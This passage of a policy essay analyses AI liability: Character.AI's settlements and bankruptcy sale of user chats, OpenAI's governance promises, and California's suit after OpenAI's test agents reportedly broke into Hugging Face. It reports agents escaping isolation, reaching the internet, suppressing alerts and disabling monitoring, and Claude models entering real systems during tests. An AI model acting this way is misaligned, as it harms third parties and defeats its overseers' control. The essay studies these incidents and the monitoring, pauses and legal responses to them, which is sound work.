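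The most useful ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other judges need not follow this early decision by one trial court. An appeal after a verdict could have produced a more authoritative ruling, and perhaps clarified whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about its own chatbot's words.

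Rivals also don't know what the settlements cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent one such case. A rival that thinks the case was equally likely to have settled for $1 million or $50 million would expect to avoid $25.5 million in settlement costs on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. Learning that the real figure was $1 million would remove that reason to buy it, while learning that it was $50 million would strengthen it. Secrecy therefore weakens deterrence when a settlement is large, but can strengthen it when the settlement is small.

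Nobody outside the negotiations knows how the two defendants divided the cost either. If Google paid most of it, the settlements are weak evidence of the liability that a small chatbot company would face on its own.

Losing the evidence from a trial is probably more harmful than losing the price it would have set. A trial would have examined which design features kept teenagers talking, what staff knew about the risks, and which safeguards they had considered and rejected. Other developers could have used that information to make their products safer, and future plaintiffs could have used it to show what reasonable care requires.

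### Bankruptcy and the sale of children's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them. As of August, the company was losing $8–9 million a month.

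The bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem. Anyone with an unsettled claim must now compete with other creditors for whatever the sale raises. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so a buyer could run the same platform without paying for past harm. The founders, who made the early design decisions, had returned to Google before Garcia sued. The threat of damages may do little to deter people who expect to leave before anyone can collect.

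The sale also put children's data at risk. Smirks and Pangs, a company incorporated one day before Character.AI chose it as the first bidder for the platform, offered $10 million in a deal that included users' chats. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier draft contract for bidders left out all nine user data conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

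Bonta said that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data. If it did, the company was willing to break that promise once it needed the money. On November 24, he announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale and wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from it.

State officials got part of what they wanted. On December 2, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, though adults' chats would still move with the platform. The winning bid was more than three times the first offer, so excluding minors' data did not prevent a much higher price. The officials could still influence the company when it had little money left to lose, because the sale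 needed court approval.

The exclusion is only as reliable as the company's age records. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably have their chats transferred with everyone else's. Character.AI also did not say in the announcement whether it will delete the data it keeps.

The ban on open-ended chats seems to have survived until the sale, perhaps because it cost so little to maintain. Its future is less certain. Karandeep Anand, who was chief executive when the company introduced the ban, left for Disney in September. Smirks and Pangs has promised in general terms to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but SB 243 would not stop it from letting teenagers back into the chats. The court could still impose stricter conditions at a hearing on the sale, which it had scheduled for December 7 and 8.

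## OpenAI's safeguards and the legal pressure after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and it only discovered they were responsible after Hugging Face raised the alarm. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

OpenAI added most of its protections for minors after a family sued, but it was already legally bound by safety commitments to two state attorneys general when the Hugging Face attack occurred. It then paused training twice and announced new safeguards, and California sued it in November. The order of events gives some idea of how much the legal threat contributed to the pauses and safeguards. The suit also shows how a company's own disclosures can become evidence against it.

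### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In October 2025, it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove those directors.

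State attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because they supervise charities on behalf of the people the charities are meant to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain. In return, Delaware formally stated that it did not object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

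The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the two most important concessions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The first concession is an unusual mixture of liability and conviction because it legally requires directors to decide as a person of conviction would. In effect, they must ignore what a promise would cost investors, but the duty doesn't determine what they decide. A director could sincerely argue that a long pause would harm the mission by letting less careful rivals take the lead, which is how Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause. The duty rules out a motive, and outsiders can rarely establish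 a director's motives without minutes or testimony.

OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to escape than a voluntary safety framework. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework when it likes, but neither side can end the agreement on its own, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. The officials also had most of their leverage before the restructuring, when they could have held up about $20 billion of investment. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that promises made under such pressure need close monitoring. Bonta's office did at least secure quarterly meetings with senior people at the company and twice-yearly meetings with members of the nonprofit's board.

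### Did the safety committee use its powers?

When the officials approved the restructuring, critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

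A committee that has delayed models is more convincing than one that only has the power to. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not published when or why the committee asked for the delays. The committee had held the same powers since September 2024, so both requests may predate the restructuring, in which case the new agreement did not cause them. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because management may have accepted the committee's authority or may have thought the delays too short to contest.

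Not For Private Gain reviewed all the concessions in September 2026, using public information. The table shows its findings on five of them.

| Commitment | What was known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The rule is in the company's charter, but the attack raised doubts about whether directors follow it |
| The committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
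| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| By late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet appointed |
| The company publishes a yearly report on progress towards the mission | First report not yet published |

The staffing problem could matter a great deal because the committee consists of part-time board members, who would struggle to check the work of a large AI developer without help. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's main remaining power is to overrule the company on safety.

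The other concern is independence. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI added two directors in the summer of 2026, but they sit on both boards and run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. They also have a duty to consider only the mission, but that is harder when their own business interests are at stake.

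On June 27, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After a further problem on July 4, the company made a repair and resumed the tests three days later. The nonprofit is supposed to have the final say on decisions like these. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, and the committee can do little about problems it doesn't know of.

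It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests. Its best-known power is over releases, and OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also has a broader right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but the contract that defines this right isn't public.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The cautious wording is right because staff who wrongly judged a test safe may not have been thinking about profit.

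### What OpenAI did next

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, partly out of concern about Astra's cyber capabilities. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

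OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research from the August measures, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The new system sends suspicious activity to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

These measures did not prevent another lapse. On September 20, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. During the pause, which lasted until October 1, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation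 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

In November, OpenAI announced several more permanent measures, starting with Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. A week later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four outside organisations as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company and can publish their own findings.

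OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and covered research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that monitoring now covers all internal uses involving tools.

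### Which came first?

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | California |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face | |
| By August 18 | Pauses some training for two weeks | |
| August or September | | Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| September 20 | Begins a second pause | |
| September 30 | | Bonta serves a subpoena |
| October 1 | Ends the second pause | Bonta announces the subpoena |
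| November 9 | Announces Control Room | |
| November 16 | Names its embedded assessors | Bonta sues |
| November 18 | Describes its safeguards from training to release | |

OpenAI began restricting its research before Bonta announced a formal investigation, and it began the second pause ten days before the subpoena. The lawsuit therefore caused neither pause. It can't have prompted the November measures either, because a day or two is too short for a company to negotiate terms with four outside organisations or build a system for halting its models.

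The prospect of a lawsuit could still have influenced all of them. OpenAI's lawyers would have expected legal trouble as soon as they learned that its agents had attacked another company. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that other authorities had sent subpoenas by October, and at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

Legal risk also gave OpenAI a reason to finish its safeguards and describe them publicly. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, and having already changed them is one of the best defences against such an order.

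But OpenAI had strong reasons to act even without a legal threat. It had lost control of its agents, some of which had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. A company that can't contain its models can't protect its secrets or easily reassure customers. Competitors may have influenced OpenAI too. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and it announced METR's inside access a month before OpenAI named its assessors.

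The legal threat probably mattered less in July, when OpenAI was dealing with an emergency, than in November, when it was deciding which safeguards to make permanent. A proposal for shared industry rules, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes OpenAI's pause as a competitive disadvantage. The pauses were short, however. OpenAI would give better evidence of a lasting commitment by continuing to pay for the extra monitoring after the lawsuit ends, particularly if its rivals spend less.

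The embedded assessors could supply some of that evidence, since they can notice if the monitoring lapses. But each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. An assessor that wants to keep its access also has some reason to be lenient, like the auditors in Gujarat whose clients chose and paid them. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods may reduce that problem.

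### California's complaint

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco against OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company and its safety decisions. The suit's front page cites public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not the restructuring agreement. That agreement leaves the state free to bring other cases.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety. A public nuisance claim avoids some weaknesses of ordinary liability because the state does not have to wait for individual victims to trace their losses to OpenAI and sue. The state can also ask a court to stop the conduct before a worse accident, which matters when the damage might exceed anything a company could pay. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to bear the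 cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Courts developed the doctrine for problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, so the state must show that it applies to AI testing. A California appeal court applied it more broadly in 2017, when it upheld an order against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies' knowledge mattered in that case, which may be why the state alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

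The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices. The state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that the company intended to deceive. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

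OpenAI has conceded some of the facts behind this claim. In August, it said its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every use of tools. It has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running during the tests that led to the attack. Whether its assurances were misleading depends on their exact wording. A company's statement that it monitors its internal coding agents could be true even if other tests are unmonitored, but a claim of constant oversight would be much harder to defend.

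The possible penalties are hard to estimate. California allows up to $2,500 per violation of its unfair competition law, and judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

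Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. This may be the most interesting request for deterrence, because a developer that skips a safeguard gains time on its rivals, and a fine unrelated to that gain may not cancel it out. Taking away the profit would cancel it out if a court could calculate the amount, but it would struggle to determine how much of OpenAI's revenue came from testing models too quickly.

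OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent" effort to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered other organisations' systems, which supports his point about other developers. But *The T.J. Hooper* established that a common failing is not a complete defence to negligence, and it is unlikely to be a complete defence to nuisance or deception either.

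### The dispute over what OpenAI withheld

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

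OpenAI has publicly answered this allegation only with a general claim that it has engaged constructively. A company under investigation may have legitimate reasons to object to a broad subpoena, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena he announced in October. OpenAI also supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents, so it can't have withheld everything. But investigators could not judge from a number alone how serious the incidents were, or whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

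If the case goes to trial, the public may learn what staff knew in June and what the directors considered. A settlement could keep that information secret, as the Character.AI settlements did.

### Keeping promises or saying less

Like SB 53, a successful deception claim would give AI developers a reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to make narrower ones, which is usually cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing that needs to be monitored. If monitoring adds 20% to that bill, as OpenAI estimates, monitoring all of it would cost another $200 million a year. The developer could avoid that expense and most of the legal risk by replacing "we monitor all internal agents" with "we monitor agents where appropriate".

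The California suit creates a similar problem for disclosures about failures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that Bonta cites both in the complaint. Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to support his claim that the danger is urgent.

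Bonta could hardly ignore such evidence, and the people whom OpenAI put at risk would object if he did. But other developers may conclude that their safety research and their employees' warnings will help plaintiffs sue them. A developer that never looked for these problems would have had less to publish and might have found it easier to call the attack unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating risks therefore applies to OpenAI, which did investigate some of them.

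California law already deals with part of this problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault. OpenAI could therefore tighten its monitoring without the change counting as proof of earlier carelessness. But the rule doesn't necessarily protect a report explaining what went wrong, which is often what other developers most need to read.

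OpenAI also faces pressure to disclose information. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework, and the restructuring agreement requires an annual report. Customers and recruits may distrust the company if it goes quiet, and investigators can demand information it doesn't volunteer. The allegation of stonewalling shows that silence carries legal risk too. However, the required documents can be vague, and investigators can't subpoena test results that nobody recorded.

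US aviation handles the conflict by partly separating reporting from punishment. Pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. A similar rule for AI developers could protect prompt, complete reports of accidents while still allowing penalties for false assurances. It would need limits, because otherwise a developer could take any risk and avoid the penalty by reporting the accident afterwards. Penalising developers for incidents they conceal, but not for those they report, would at least give them a reason to report.

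### Anthropic's own incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and concluded that the models had behaved recklessly. Anthropic had intended the tests to be simulations but had accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

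The timing of Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it had motives besides conviction. After OpenAI's announcement, any developer running similar tests had good reason to check its records and publish what it found before a victim or a journalist did. The affected organisations might also have had claims against Anthropic if they had learned of the intrusions later. Still, the disclosure shows that the risk of liability did not keep Anthropic silent.

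The November suit names only OpenAI's two entities, but Bonta had reasons to start with OpenAI however open its rivals had been. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact, and Bonta accuses the company of missing weeks of warning signs. Anthropic's absence from the suit therefore doesn't show that candour protected it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also mentions continued monitoring of the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. If Bonta or another official pursues Anthropic, its published accounts would be an obvious place to start.

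## Company lobbying for and against legal duties

California can sue OpenAI only under laws that legislators could narrow, postpone or override. A safety commitment that rests on liability is therefore only as durable as the law behind it. Since 2025, some companies have lobbied for weaker legal duties, some have asked for stronger ones, and OpenAI has done both.

### Europe drops one law and delays another

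In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from systems they could not examine. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, such as one in the AI Act, and that the breach had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused it. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In Shavell's model, both measures raise q, the chance that a company pays for the harm it causes.

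The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology companies had opposed the proposal mainly through their trade associations, which argued that the EU had just revised its Product Liability Directive and did not need a second law. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, said that only big technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

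The trade associations were partly right, because the revised directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold from December 9, 2026. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does little for someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects.

The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for hiring systems. It had planned to apply its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year delay. The Commission also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies needed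 were not ready. Still, the delay favored companies that had counted on it over those that prepared on time, which spent money early for no legal benefit.

### Overriding state laws in the United States

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic opposed it, and Amodei later complained that it would have blocked state rules "without instituting any federal legislation". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave companies some reason to doubt that those laws would survive, though it could not repeal them.

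Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state law. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz) mentions complaints about how far the draft would override state law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a narrower bill drawn from it in July, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

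November's elections made stronger rules more likely, but not certain. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want strict regulation but notes that the president could veto any bill.

People in the industry have also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

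### Legal protection for companies that publish

Some bills would reduce liability for developers that publish safety documents. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which covers errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI. Developers would be immune from many civil suits over these errors if they had published a description of the model and the instructions governing its behaviour. They would still be liable for recklessness.

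A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer had to publish its safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

There is a reasonable case for protecting developers, since they can't control everything their customers do and the promise of protection might persuade a reluctant company to publish. But a developer could have qualified for protection under the Illinois bill with a weak safety plan, so Krawiec's objection to cosmetic compliance programmes applies to the bill too. The bill would also have removed liability for ordinary carelessness in the largest disasters, where deterrence is already weaker because a company can't lose more than it owns.

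A better bargain would make legal protection depend on an outside check. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers, who would in exchange be protected from lawsuits over misuse by customers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. This would be an improvement only if the certifiers were willing to fail a paying client, which the auditors in Gujarat generally were not.

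### Companies that asked for limits

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On July 28, the first day, it had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

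The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The request was modest because it committed no company to slow down and set no conditions for doing so. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the plan within hours, as did Elon Musk, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

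Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Rivals who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and the same law limited how the chemical industry could punish members of Responsible Care. Saunders (2026) writes in *AIPolitics 29* that legislators had drafted the antitrust bill the AI companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on a bill on electricity costs instead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to "go ahead" without waiting for anyone's permission.

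On November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. By Parekh's account, a company would have to assess a frontier model's risks when it began training the model, when it began using it internally, and before releasing it. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. If a model exceeded set capability thresholds, the company could not proceed with it without matching safeguards. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly lets developers write their own rules.

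Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". However, OpenAI published its own proposal the same day.

OpenAI had already moved towards binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 9), Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He also endorsed four California bills, including a later version of SB 813. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, though The Next Web described it in a headline from the same period as a law the company "once fought".

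That change of position could be sincere, since OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents. It also came when regulation looked more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. OpenAI's support will be easier to judge when it has to decide whether to back a bill with a deadline or threshold that would delay one of its models.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

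In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported a week earlier that such limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

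To calculate perplexity, testers run a model through a text and record the probability, pᵢ, that it gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. For N fragments:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

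A perplexity score is harder to dispute than a company's opinion of its own model, provided everyone uses the same text and method. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. A developer can make a model much better at hacking through later training or better tools without improving its perplexity, so OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a bit harsh for a first proposal, but nobody could enforce it as written.

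### Why a company might want a rule it won't follow alone

Sacks challenged companies that think slowing down is right to "go ahead" and do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer, that a company that slows down alone may lose to the others. The signatories of the July letter cited "intense competitive pressure".

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either hold back until their safeguards are ready or race ahead. The table uses invented numbers to show what each would gain, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its own losses from accidents.

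| No penalty | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Company A does better by racing whatever Company B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing instead of 8, and if B races, A gets 5 instead of 2. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, although each would get 8 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each would gain by breaking it.

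Now suppose a law takes $4 billion from any developer that races.

| $4 billion penalty for racing | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Holding back now leaves A better off whether the other developer holds back ($8 billion instead of $6 billion) or races ($2 billion instead of $1 billion). Both developers therefore hold back, neither pays the penalty, and each ends up $3 billion better off than in the race. A company could therefore lobby sincerely for this law while racing until it passes.

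In this example, however, the penalty must exceed $3 billion to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If the chance of enforcement is one half, it must exceed $6 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would make no practical difference.

The law also has to cover both developers. If it applied only to A, A would hold back and get 2 while B raced and got 10. This is why companies prefer national rules to rules in one state, and why opponents of a US slowdown often bring up China.

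Conviction can have the same effect as the penalty. If A's leaders would sacrifice more than $3 billion to avoid racing, they would hold back whatever B did. Real companies usually have some conviction, but less than that. Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference gives some idea of how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to wait too. Even the 14-day wait isn't a firm promise, because Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments.

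### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Large companies can benefit from costly rules because they spread the cost over more revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million.

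Sacks's most specific complaint was about a bill circulating in Congress in October, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but that is a reason to raise the threshold over time or add a revenue test like California's, not to leave every developer unregulated.

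Lehane said that the duties should apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies building the most capable models, and not to startups. A waiting period also hurts the leader most, since companies behind the frontier can catch up while it waits. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass laws stricter than the federal one, whereas a company interested only in protecting its position would more likely want one predictable national rule.

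The companies are still not neutral. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection supports binding rules, as long as someone other than Anthropic writes them. Sacks, by contrast, told CBS News in September that fears about AI are "becoming a panic", so his complaint about regulatory capture is partly an objection to regulating at all.

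### Weil's case for stronger liability

Legislators could also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Strict liability suits a technology for which nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires.

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe earlier, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) in smaller accidents that reveal that risk. Suppose a flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that the developer would survive. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million (1% of $10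 billion), which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Many developers could not pay $10 billion, so Weil would also require them to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Insurers would have to price the risk before any harm occurred, and a developer that could not find an insurer could not release its model. Premiums would also affect managers who expect to leave before any victim wins in court, as Character.AI's founders did.

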